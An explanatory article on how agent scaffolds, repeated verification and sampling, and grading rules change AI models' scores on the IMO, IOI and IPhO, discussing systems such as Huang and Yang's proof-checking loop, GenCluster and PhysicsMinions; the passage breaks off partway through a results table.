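# How agent scaffolds and test-time compute change AI scores on science olympiads

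## What an olympiad score measures and what surrounds the model

The international science olympiads are annual competitions in which national teams of secondary-school students sit hard exams in one subject. AI researchers have used five of them to test language models: the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), the International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO), the International Biology Olympiad (IBO), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest. Researchers give a model the same exams the students sat, mark its answers against the official scheme, and compare its total with the marks that won medals.

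Two research teams can get very different olympiad scores from the same model because they differ in how they show it the figures, how many tries they allow, how long they let it run, whether further model calls check its work, and who grades the answers.

### The exams and their medals

The formats in the table come from IPhO's *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads*, the IChO regulations (2021), IBO's *Participation* page, IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) and the IOI contest rules (2026). IBO and IOI publish the medal shares for biology and informatics separately.

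| Olympiad | Theory or contest papers | Marks | Laboratory exam | Gold medals | All medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO | 3 problems in 5 hours | 30 | 20 marks | top 8% | top 50% |
| IChO | one paper of 4 to 5 hours | 60 | 40 marks | top 10–12% | top 60–66% |
| IBO | about 100 mostly closed-ended tasks, typically in two 3-hour papers | half of the ranking | half of the ranking | about 10% | about 60% |
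| IMO | 6 problems over two days, 4.5 hours a day | 42 | none | about one twelfth | about half |
| IOI | 6 tasks over two days, 5 hours a day | 600 | none | at least one twelfth | at least half |

Laboratory work makes up a large part of the three science olympiads, and a language model without apparatus cannot do it. For that reason, *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from thirteen olympiad papers, tested only theory. An AI system's "gold medal" in physics therefore normally refers to a theory score out of 30, while students earn their medals on a total of 50 marks that includes practical work. To compare the two, researchers have to set their own thresholds for gold, silver and bronze. *ScienceArena* based its thresholds on the contestants' theory scores, which put gold at IPhO 2025 at 23.4 out of 30. The comparison is less exact in biology because IBO ranks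 contestants by T-scores, which restate each mark by its distance from the average contestant's. IBO weights the theory and practical T-scores equally, so a raw theory total does not correspond to a fixed place in the ranking.

Medals also depend on rank rather than a fixed standard. The gold cutoff falls when the exam is hard. The IChO limits the share of students who can receive each medal and, within those limits, sets the cutoffs to leave the widest gap in marks between students with different medals.

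Olympiad exams award marks in small increments. In IPhO's ten-point problem *Hydrogen and galaxies* (2025), the first question is worth 0.2 points for finding the speed of an electron in a circular orbit. Chemistry examiners use consequential marking, so a contestant who makes an early mistake and then reasons correctly from it loses marks for it only once. IChO's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2025) deducts a point for a missing carbon atom in the ring of one compound, but it gives an incorrect structure for another compound the full two points if the structure is consistent with a related molecule and has the right amount of hydrogen added. In mathematics, each proof gets a whole number of points from zero to seven, and the IMO reserves seven for a complete and correct argument. A computer grades IOI programs. Each task has subtasks, each subtask has test cases, and a program's score for a subtask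 is normally its lowest score on any of those test cases.

Human contestants also have team leaders who can argue for their marks. At the IPhO, leaders receive copies of their students' scripts and discuss the marks with the examiners. At the IMO, leaders and official coordinators have to agree on every score or refer the dispute to a higher level. Language models usually have no one to argue for their answers.

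Zhao and colleagues chose these exams because many popular benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, or may have leaked into their training data, and because multiple-choice questions cannot test a long derivation. Experts write new olympiad papers every year, and the organisers publish them afterwards with solutions and marking schemes. Human scores help readers interpret a model's score. But once a paper is public, any later model may have trained on it. A physics paper also has only three problems, so one question can carry 4% of the total.

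### One question from exam paper to mark

Question A.3 in the third problem of the IPhO 2025 paper, about bubbles in a glass of champagne, is worth 1.2 marks out of 30. The student has to write the amount of carbon dioxide in a bubble in terms of its radius, work out how the radius grows under two rival models, decide which model fits a plot of measured radii, and calculate a constant from the plot.

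IPhO's *T3 solution* starts by equating the gas that enters through the bubble's surface with the increase in the gas inside, so the radius grows at a rate proportional to the inflow per unit area. If that inflow is inversely proportional to the radius, the square of the radius grows linearly with time; if it does not depend on the radius, the radius itself does. A solver can tell which case applies only from the plot, and can therefore get all the algebra right and still lose marks by misreading the figure.

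The organisers publish the question as a PDF. Somebody then has to convert the equations and labels into a form a model can process, and losing a subscript can make the question unanswerable. Zhao and colleagues used text-recognition software and multimodal models for the conversion, then had olympiad medalists check the result against the original.

The team must also decide whether to supply a question's figure as an image, replace it with a written description, or leave it out. Zhao and colleagues compared these options using twelve models that accept images and twelve questions that depend on one. The models averaged 72.75% of the marks with the original images, 71.73% with careful descriptions and 49.85% with no visual information. The gap of about one point between images and descriptions is too small to distinguish from chance, though in chemistry images had a five-point advantage.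 These averages do not rule out the risk that a description gives away part of what the student has to work out. In the champagne question, for example, a caption stating that the points lie on a straight line would reveal which model to use for the data.

The prompt can contain the whole problem, or one part at a time with the earlier answers still in view. It can also coach the model in exam technique. Zhao and colleagues tell their model to show enough reasoning for a grader to find the steps that earn partial credit. Evaluators also choose which tools the model gets. IPhO students may use an approved calculator and IMO students may not, but a model with a programming tool could fit a line through the champagne data numerically. With web search, it might find the official solution.

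Token limits and timeouts can lower a score because a model may reach them before it finishes answering. A token limit caps the amount of text the model may produce, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A timeout caps the running time and cuts off an unfinished answer. Zhao and colleagues resend the request up to five times if the response is empty, incomplete or contains nothing concrete, and they keep the first valid response. They don't check responses against the marking scheme before retrying, so the model gets another attempt when an answer is missing but not when it is wrong. A team without this retry rule would record a zero for a missing answer.

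If the team allows several attempts, something has to choose which answer to submit. The answer is then graded by either a human expert or an LLM judge, a language model that marks submitted answers, usually against the official scheme. On another graph-reading question in the same physics paper, Zhao and colleagues' human graders found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had the right theory and the correct curve but had used the wrong point on it. They gave the answer 0.3 out of 0.5, whereas a grader who looked only at the final number would have given it zero.

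The harness is everything on this path except the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, found that many harness settings can also change scores on exams other than olympiads.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A team can use it in two ways.

One way to use more test-time compute is to let the model reason for longer within a single attempt. Current models write out their working before they answer, and vendors offer a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they write. With more effort, the model might redo an integral or notice that its units do not match. The attempt still produces only one answer.

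The other way is to call the model again, either for a fresh attempt or to check and repair an existing one. The software that organises these calls is an agent scaffold. It typically gives the calls roles, such as solver and checker, and often supplies tools. A model together with its scaffold is a system, while a bare model answers from one prompt or conversation, with no tools and no other calls to check or combine its work. One bare-model call at the highest effort may still use more computation than a scaffold that makes five short calls. Separate attempts can run in parallel, so they need not take longer than the slowest one, whereas a single long chain of reasoning is more likely to hit a token limit or a timeout.

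Extra attempts help only if the system can identify which one to submit. Best-of-N means making N attempts and using a selection rule to choose one without the answer key. The rule might be a majority vote on the final answer or a score from another model call. Pass@k, by contrast, is the score when the best of k attempts is picked using the official marks.

For a question that is either right or wrong, pass@k has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that a failure on one makes failure on the next no more likely. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

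pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 4, the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or 0.24, and pass@4 is 0.76.

The solver is no better than before. Anyone who submitted one of the four answers at random would still be right 30% of the time, and the other 46 points come from looking at the official marks. A student in an exam hall has to decide what to hand in before the marks exist, which is why pass@k is not an exam result. It is a ceiling on what selection could achieve. If s is the chance that the selection rule picks a right answer when there is at least one among the N, then

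best-of-N = s × pass@N.

A rule that finds a right answer in 80% of such cases would score 0.8 × 0.76, or about 61%.

The IOI is a partial exception because its rules allow something close to pass@k. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs for each task, sees the score for each subtask after every submission, and keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. In the IOI's example, a contestant submits two programs for a task with two subtasks. The first earns 30 and 10 points and the second earns 0 and 40, so the final score is 70. Many scored attempts can therefore be legitimate in a programming contest, whereas a physics contestant submits only one script per paper.

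Partial credit complicates the definition, because the best attempt can mean the best whole script or the best answer to each question. Suppose a model answers two ten-mark questions twice, earning 9 and 4 marks the first time and 5 and 8 the second. Each script totals 13 marks, but combining the better answer to each question gives 17.

The formula's weaker assumption is that attempts are independent. A model that always solves 30% of an exam's questions and never solves the rest has an average of 0.3, but after four attempts it has still solved only 30%, not the 76% the formula predicts. Real models fall between this case and full independence, so putting an exam-wide average into the formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts whenever some questions are harder for the model than others.

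### What a check is worth

A scaffold without the answer key needs other evidence that a solution is right. Many use a verifier, which is a model call or program that checks a candidate solution before submission. An LLM judge, by contrast, grades the solution after submission and normally has the marking scheme. A verifier can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as it is more likely to pass a right solution than a wrong one.

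Suppose that a model produces 1,000 solutions and 300 are right. The verifier passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. It lets through 270 right solutions and 140 wrong ones, so 270 of the 410 accepted solutions are right, or about 66%. Now put those 410 through a second check that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. It passes 243 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones, and about 90% of what remains is right. In general, if the verifier passes a share a of right solutions and a share b of wrong ones, the proportion right after m independent checks is

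p·a^m / (p·a^m + (1 − p)·b^m).

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted solution is right by a/b, here 4.5.

That 90% is the accuracy of the accepted solutions, not an exam score. The two checks also rejected 57 correct solutions. A system that made one attempt and left the page blank whenever a check failed would score 24%, which is worse than submitting everything. Checking raises the score when a rejection triggers a new attempt. If the system may make up to four independent attempts and submits the first that passes, it answers correctly about 58% of the time with one check and 64% with two. The maximum possible with four attempts (pass@4) is 76%. If the system may continue until a solution passes both checks, it reaches 90%, using an average of nearly four attempts and five checks, or about nine model calls instead of one.

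All of this again assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when a model checks its own work. The wrong solutions that pass the first check are the ones with convincing mistakes, and the same model may well find them convincing again. If the second check passes 80% of the 140 surviving wrong solutions instead of 20%, and still passes 90% of the right ones, then 243 right solutions and 112 wrong ones remain. Accuracy rises from 66% to 68% rather than to 90%. If the second check always repeats the first verdict, it uses more compute without improving accuracy.

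Extra attempts can all fail in the same way. In the champagne question, if the written description of the plot is wrong, every solver and checker that relies on it starts from the same error, and a majority vote will tend to confirm it. A checker that is given the original image, or a program that works from the data points, has a better chance of catching the mistake because it does not rely on the description.

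## Repeated checking at the IMO and mass sampling at the IOI in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that month's IMO, just enough for a gold medal. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its model's proofs, and Google said its model finished within the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, Google had needed two to three days of computation to reach a silver-medal score.

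Neither model was publicly available. The models that were available fell short of bronze on the same problems, even when each submitted the best of 32 proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) then reported that three of these models could solve five problems if they repeatedly checked and repaired their own proofs. In October, a team at NVIDIA reached gold level on the IOI 2025 problems using an open-weight model that wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem and a scaffold that chose which ones to submit.

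### The best of 32 proofs

The below-bronze scores come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a platform that tests models on new mathematics contests. The researchers had each of six models write 32 proofs for every IMO 2025 problem. Each model then compared its own proofs two at a time in a knockout bracket, and the winning proof went to human graders. The researchers ran this procedure four times and averaged the scores. Contests rarely publish their marking schemes, so the graders wrote one that gave partial credit. Two graders independently marked each anonymised proof.

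GPT-5 did best, averaging 16 points out of 42, but a bronze medal required 19. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 and xAI's Grok 4 averaged 5.

These scores already come from scaffolds rather than bare models. A knockout among 32 proofs has 31 matches, so each submitted proof took at least 63 model calls. One run through the six problems cost about $54 with GPT-5 and $108 with Gemini. One grader estimated from some of the raw proofs that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection step. But the knockout only chooses among finished proofs, so if all 32 have a gap, the submitted proof will have one too.

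### Five clean checks before acceptance

Huang and Yang's pipeline can repair a proof as well as reject it. One model plays every role, without web search, code or other tools.

The pipeline first prompts the model for a rigorous solution. The prompt states that a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as a failure. If the model cannot find a complete proof, it should present only what it can prove, such as a key lemma or one case. Huang and Yang read a random sample of these first drafts and found most of them poor. They attributed this to the limit on reasoning in a single call, which was 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens, and the model almost always used its full allowance.

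In the next call, the model receives its draft with an instruction to improve it and a second allowance of reasoning tokens. Huang and Yang saw the proofs get noticeably better at this stage, before any verification. Part of the pipeline's benefit therefore comes from letting the model reason for longer than one call permits.

The same model then acts as verifier, with a different prompt. It checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report, but does not try to fix anything. The report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the logic. One example in the prompt is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 2 is not greater than 3. After finding a critical error, the verifier skips every later step that relies on it, but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may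 be true but needs a better argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed. The verifier assumes such a step is true and continues, so a single report can cover the whole proof.

In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes mistaken complaints. It then revises the proof and sends it back to the verifier. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it can keep the step and explain it more clearly. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects one if the verifier keeps finding critical errors or major gaps. Huang and Yang run the whole procedure from scratch several times for each problem.

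Five passes is a demanding standard. If the verifier from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, made five independent checks, 59% of the right solutions and about 0.03% of the wrong ones would pass all five. However, a model that checks its own proofs will not make independent mistakes, and Huang and Yang did not measure their verifier's error rates. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes flags gaps that no mathematician would mind. An unnecessary flag usually leads only to another revision, while a missed error can end up in the final proof.

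### How to read five problems out of six

All three models solved Problems 1 to 5 with the pipeline and failed Problem 6.

| Model | Best of 32: average points out of 42 | Best of 32: share of marks | Solved with Huang and Yang's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 38% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 32% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 12% | 5 of 6 |

Two of the percentages in Huang and Yang's comparison need correcting. They give the pipeline's accuracy as 85.7%, but five full solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. They also cite a 21.4% baseline for Grok 4, but Balunovic and colleagues report 5 points, or 12%. The improvement is very large with either set of numbers.

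A bigger concern is that different people judged the two sides. MathArena's experts marked the baseline against a written scheme, whereas Huang and Yang assessed their own system and printed its proofs in full as evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified their result. In the first version of the work, which covered only Gemini, Huang and Yang had also given the model hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. A hint like that from someone who knows a solution can save a model a great deal of searching. They later obtained proofs of both problems without hints by using more compute, and the table counts only hint-free proofs.

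Better evidence came from the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored the solutions at 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. Those scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human participants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper by the MathArena team, explains that the team's experts wrote marking schemes for the ten problems and graded the solutions by hand. Because an outside team both ran the code and graded the solutions, the gain of 37 percentage points is more trustworthy than the larger one at the IMO.

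Neither comparison separates the effect of repairing proofs from the effect of using more compute. A proof that passes on the first try needs seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), far fewer than the 63 behind each baseline proof. But a proof that goes through many corrections over several runs could need hundreds, and Huang and Yang do not give a total. For the baseline, Epoch AI estimated that MathArena's bracket multiplied test-time compute by 10 to 100.

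The exam also exaggerated the jump. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI looked at difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the first five problems of 2025 between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Only two other IMO problems since 2000 had received a rating that high. A system that became reliable on medium problems would therefore go straight to 35 points and stop there. This helps explain why three models with very different baselines all got the same score as OpenAI's and Google's experimental models.

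The pipeline failed on Problem 6 with all three models, however often they checked and revised. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim that each tile must lie entirely to the left or right of the bare squares.

### SU-01 with and without the loop

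In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (May 2026), Li, Zhan and colleagues used Huang and Yang's loop with a much smaller model, SU-01. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. SU-01 was better prepared for the loop than the models of 2025 because its training included critiques and repairs of faulty proofs.

Li and colleagues published their scaffold's stopping rules. The scaffold accepts a proof after it passes five checks in a row and abandons a run after ten failed checks in a row. Each run can include up to 30 cycles of checking and revision, and the scaffold allows up to ten runs per problem.

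| Test | SU-01 alone | SU-01 with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench, overall | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic problems | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced problems | 38.1% | 49.5% |
| IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| USAMO 2026 (the US national olympiad) | 15 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| IPhO 2024 theory | 23.5 of 30 | 25.3 of 30 |
| IPhO 2025 theory | 20.3 of 30 | 21.7 of 30 |

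The cleanest comparison is on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader throughout. On the two mathematics olympiads, the grader changed along with the scaffold. Software graded SU-01's direct answers, while three gold medallists graded the proofs from the loop, and Li and colleagues kept the lowest of the three scores. Taking the lowest score should count against the loop, so the loop probably helped a lot, but it is impossible to tell how many of the 14 extra points at IMO 2025 came from the change of grader.

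The IMO problems may also have been in SU-01's training data, since they had been public for months when Li and colleagues trained it. The team did filter contaminated problems out of the training prompts. The USAMO 2026 problems were newer, and SU-01's 35 points on them equalled the best score among 340 human contestants. SU-01, too, failed to solve IMO Problem 6.

The loop helped least in physics. At IPhO 2025 it recovered about 14% of the marks SU-01 had missed, compared with 30% on IMO-ProofBench. Whether SU-01 earned a physics gold depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues put the 2025 threshold at 19.7, which SU-01 cleared even without the loop, but its best score falls short of the 23.4 that Zhao and colleagues used in *ScienceArena*. PhysicsMinions, a multi-agent system built for physics olympiads, uses a similar loop of solving, checking and revising.

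According to published token counts for this kind of checking on USAMO 2026, a typical first draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 28,700. A proof that needed one revision and then passed five checks would therefore use about 330,000 tokens, three times as many as a direct answer. A problem that used all ten runs and all 30 cycles in each would take roughly 35 million.

### Choosing which programs to submit

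Proof-checking scaffolds use their compute to read and rewrite a few candidates. In programming, researchers have more often generated very many candidates and then tried to find the good ones. OpenAI did this for IOI 2024, with up to 10,000 solutions per problem. It reported another gold-level result at IOI 2025, with 533.29 points out of 600, but did not disclose its method. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a scaffold meant to be reproducible, which reached gold level with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

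The six problems at IOI 2025 had 39 subtasks. Samadi and colleagues turned each subtask into a separate question and removed everything that concerned only the other subtasks. The model wrote up to 5,000 programs for each subtask, or up to 195,000 in total, and the scaffold discarded any that did not compile. Because the IOI allows only 50 submissions per problem, nearly all of the remaining programs had to be discarded too.

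To shrink the pool, GenCluster groups candidate programs by their outputs. The model writes 100 small programs that generate test inputs for the subtask, and another 100 that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The scaffold keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, and continues until it has 100 inputs. It then runs every candidate on all of them and puts candidates with identical outputs into one cluster. If a cluster's programs crash or print nothing on any input, the scaffold discards the cluster.

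At this point the scaffold has clusters of programs that agree, but no correct outputs to check them against. It therefore ranks the clusters by running a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster in ten matches against random opponents. In each match, the model reads two programs and picks the one it judges more likely to be correct. The scaffold varies which program comes first, since models can favour an answer because of its position. It then ranks the clusters by number of wins.

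GenCluster starts with the last subtask of each problem, which is usually the hardest. It submits one program from each of the top clusters in turn, then the next program from each. Once a program earns full marks on the subtask, it moves on to another subtask. Samadi and colleagues did the scoring themselves, using the IOI's official grading programs and the contest's time and memory limits.

With 50 candidates per subtask, GenCluster scored 332.27 points on average. The score rose steadily with pools of 100, 500 and 1,000 candidates, and reached 446.75 with 5,000. That last score comes from a single run. The best silver medallist had 436.72 points, so GenCluster passed the gold threshold by about ten points at most.

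Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 candidates per subtask, which isolates the value of selection.

| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters that agree most with the majority's outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
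| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Random choice from 5,000 candidates did worse than GenCluster with 50. Voting barely helped, because most programs are wrong on the hardest subtasks and a large cluster may share a common mistake. Reasoning length worked poorly for choosing from the whole pool, where it can reflect confusion as much as care, but it worked well for choosing among programs that behaved alike.

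The tournament was still far from perfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters, but the 50 submissions allowed per problem have to cover all its subtasks, and a problem can have twelve. Samadi and colleagues also calculated the score without a submission limit, which corresponds to pass@k, and found that GenCluster fell further behind it as the pool of programs grew. Extra matches stopped helping much after about ten per cluster, perhaps because the model had reached the limit of its ability to judge programs. The tournament used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs did.

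The amount of compute changed which model scored higher. Without a submission limit, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B beat the smaller gpt-oss-20b with only a few attempts each, but gained less from additional attempts. Qwen3 also stopped improving once it could reason for about 48,000 tokens, while both gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limit of 120,000. Even if all 5,000 attempts per subtask could be submitted, only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold among the four open-weight models that Samadi and colleagues tested.

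### What a program reveals and a proof does not

GenCluster can sort thousands of candidate programs into far fewer groups by running them. Proofs in ordinary language can't be grouped this way. Two proofs can reach the same answer and differ in the one step that makes one of them invalid, and a person or a model has to read both to find it. A wrong program also uses up only one of 50 scored tries, whereas an IMO contestant hands in a single proof per problem. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and Google's silver-medal system of 2024 used formal proofs for algebra and number theory. Huang and Yang preferred ordinary language because formal proofs are long and hard for people to read.

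The difference is smaller than it appears, because GenCluster must rely on a model's judgement to choose the right cluster. Physics is an intermediate case. A scaffold can compare the final numbers from several attempts, but matching answers do not show that the derivation is sound.

By 2026 NVIDIA had combined mass sampling with repeated checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took part officially in IMO 2026, where the contest's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold line. Three versions of the open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts gave it full marks. If no proof qualified, the system sent up to 16 of the best back for repair with the verifiers' criticisms,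 producing another 192 attempts per round. The search on each problem lasted at most eight rounds, including the first.

Huang and Yang had suggested that different models might catch one another's mistakes, and the NVIDIA team found some support for mixing models when writing proofs. Doubling the number of attempts by one version of Nemotron added little, but a second version solved problems that the first could not. Checking proofs was harder to improve. The system's own verifiers and a separate group of models that the team ran afterwards both scored its six proofs at about 32 points in total. Both scored Problems 3 and 6 too high, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a shared blind spot, and more verdicts from similar models would be unlikely to remove it.

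The system found all six of its submitted proofs within 100 minutes, using 707 million tokens, and the remaining 1.6 billion tokens of the competition run produced nothing better. The team let the search continue after the contest, and after almost eight and a half hours it found a stronger attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 out of 7 points.

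## PhysicsMinions, a multi-agent system tested on seven physics olympiads

Huang and Yang's loop of checking and repair only had to handle text. In *PhysicsMinions*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2025) adapted it to physics exams, which also include figures, units and measured data. Their scaffold raised the average score of Intern-S1, an open-weight model that accepts images, from 15.9 to 20.8 on the IPhO 2025 theory paper. They put the gold line at 19.7 and reported the first gold on that paper by an open-weight model of this kind. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a scaffold built on Google's Gemini has since earned full theory marks. Intern-S1's improvement looks real, but its gold is less certain because it depends on a setting that the team chose by its score on the same exam.

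### HiPhO and the higher of two marks

The scores and the gold line both come from *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark compiled from 13 theory exams that seven physics competitions set in 2024 and 2025. The competitions range from the IPhO to F=MA, an American multiple-choice test in mechanics. The benchmark leaves out laboratory work and questions that ask for a drawing, so a model can earn at most 29.4 of the 30 marks at IPhO 2025. Eight people worked on both the benchmark and PhysicsMinions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory led both projects and also developed Intern-S1.

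HiPhO marks each solution in two ways. The first looks only at the final answer. A program compares it with the official one, and if they don't match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether they are equivalent. A correct answer earns full marks for the question. The second follows the official marking scheme. Gemini reads the solution against one criterion at a time and awards points for each. The higher mark counts:

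question score = max(answer mark, step mark).

A correct answer therefore earns full marks even if the derivation has a gap, while a wrong answer can still earn marks for sound steps. This favours a model that reaches correct results but justifies them badly. The judge's overly generous marks also affect the score more often than its overly harsh ones, because a mark that is too low has no effect when the other mark is higher. Only seven of the 13 papers have an official marking scheme, so for the other six, including F=MA, the judge has no official steps to mark.

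To check the judge, Yu, Wan and colleagues compared its marks with a human expert's on two scripts from IPhO 2024.

| Model that wrote the script | Human expert | Judge, steps | Judge, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 |

The step totals are within half a mark of the expert's, whereas with the older GPT-4o as judge they were 5.9 and 4.4 marks too low. Some of the close agreement comes from errors that cancel out. In one part of Gemini's script the judge gave 6.0 marks where the expert gave 4.4, and in another it gave 2.8 against the expert's 3.8.

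The comparison also tests the two marks separately, whereas HiPhO reports the higher one for each question. Taking the higher mark for each of the six parts would bring Gemini's total to 25.1, which is still close to the expert's total. Taking it for each question could raise the total further but not lower it. However, the comparison uses two scripts by models without a scaffold, so it doesn't test how the judge marks solutions that a scaffold has revised several times to satisfy a verifier.

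The gold line is generous because Yu, Wan and colleagues set it at the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, which was 19.7 in 2025. That student may have made up the marks in the laboratory exam. Zhao and colleagues' stricter line of 23.4 is above all of PhysicsMinions' averages on the theory exam. Among models without an agent scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on HiPhO, 22.7 marks, and 21 of the 37 human gold medallists scored higher.

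### How the scaffold works

PhysicsMinions uses one model in several roles, which its developers group into three "studios".

The Visual Studio turns each figure into a structured text description. For a plot, the model records the axes, units and ranges, the value of each curve at every labelled tick, and special points such as peaks and crossings. The prompt requires it to write "unknown" for any value it can't read. The model then repeatedly improves the description and checks it against the image until the description has passed enough checks. The solver receives the description, with any remaining misreadings, instead of the image. On an IPhO 2025 question about the positions of three peaks on a curve, PhysicsMinions read two correctly and put the third in the wrong place.

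The published prompt for checking figures also contradicts itself. The model has to answer whether the description is correct. Its instructions are to answer "yes" if it finds any error, but to list the errors if the answer is "no". The paper does not report how often this affected the model's answers.

In the Logic Studio, a solver writes a summary and a detailed solution, using a prompt adapted from Huang and Yang's. An "introspector" then improves the solution, first on its own and later in response to bug reports. As in the mathematical version, it can reject a bug report and explain the disputed step more clearly.

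The Review Studio has two verifiers, and neither may solve or correct anything. The physics verifier first looks for bad unit conversions, wrong constants, unsupported assumptions and formulas applied to the wrong kind of quantity. If it finds a serious problem, the solution goes straight back to the introspector. Otherwise, the general verifier checks whether the solution answers the question, then checks the logic and algebra step by step.

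By default, the system accepts a solution after it passes both verifiers twice in a row. Any failure resets the count, and after two failures in a row the solver starts over. A single parameter, CV ("consecutive verifications"), sets both limits, so a higher CV makes the system stricter about accepting a solution and slower to abandon one. The process stops after five rounds.

In the published pseudocode, the introspector revises the solution at the start of every round, so the version that passes the second time may differ from the one that passed the first time. Under this scheme, a question without a figure takes 7 to 23 model calls.

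### A question that rose from 0.2 to 1.1 marks

Yu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the review process with question A.6 of the champagne problem at IPhO 2025. It asks how quickly champagne in a glass loses its dissolved carbon dioxide.

The official solution counts the bubbles. If bubbles form at N places, each releasing f bubbles a second, then N·f bubbles reach the surface every second. The volume of gas in each one depends on the cube of its final radius, which an earlier answer shows to be proportional to the bubble's growth rate. The growth rate is in turn proportional to c − c₀, the amount by which the concentration of dissolved gas exceeds its equilibrium value. The champagne therefore loses gas at a rate proportional to the excess:

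dc/dt = −(c − c₀)/τ, where τ = ρgV / (18πNfηKH).

Here ρ, η, V and H are the density, viscosity, volume and height of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and K is a constant from question A.3. The excess decays exponentially, and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

Intern-S1 alone scored 0.2 of the 1.1 marks. Within the scaffold, the physics verifier detected that the model's expression for τ did not have units of time. In the correct expression, the numerator is a force and the denominator is a force per second, so the result is in seconds. The introspector found the wrong variable and replaced it. The general verifier then found a less obvious mistake in the calculation of how much gas a bubble contains. The bubbles grow more slowly as the champagne goes flat, and the solution had mishandled this. After another correction, the solution received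 full marks.

A verifier can help even when it is the same model as the solver. By checking units, it can find that τ is wrong without repeating the derivation. To find the second error, the verifier had to follow the argument itself. The team chose this question as an illustration, so this example doesn't show how often the verifiers succeed.

HiPhO's marking rule also affects the size of the jump. The marking scheme for IPhO's *Champagne!* problem gives 0.3 marks for the differential equation, 0.2 for τ, and 0.6 for the steps that lead to them. Under HiPhO's rule, correct final answers earn all 1.1 marks regardless of the steps. The official scheme is more lenient on τ, giving full credit even if the factor of 18π is missing or different. HiPhO can give credit for such an answer only through the marks for steps.

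### Gains for four models

The team tested four models on the seven HiPhO exam papers from 2025 and averaged each model's scores over three runs. For three of the models, the scores without PhysicsMinions match HiPhO's earlier averages over eight runs. The fourth, InternVL3.5, was not in the original benchmark.

| Model | IPhO 2025, alone | IPhO 2025, with PhysicsMinions | Golds in 7 exams, alone | Golds in 7 exams, with PhysicsMinions |
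|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (proprietary) | 20.2 | 21.5 | 6 | 7 |
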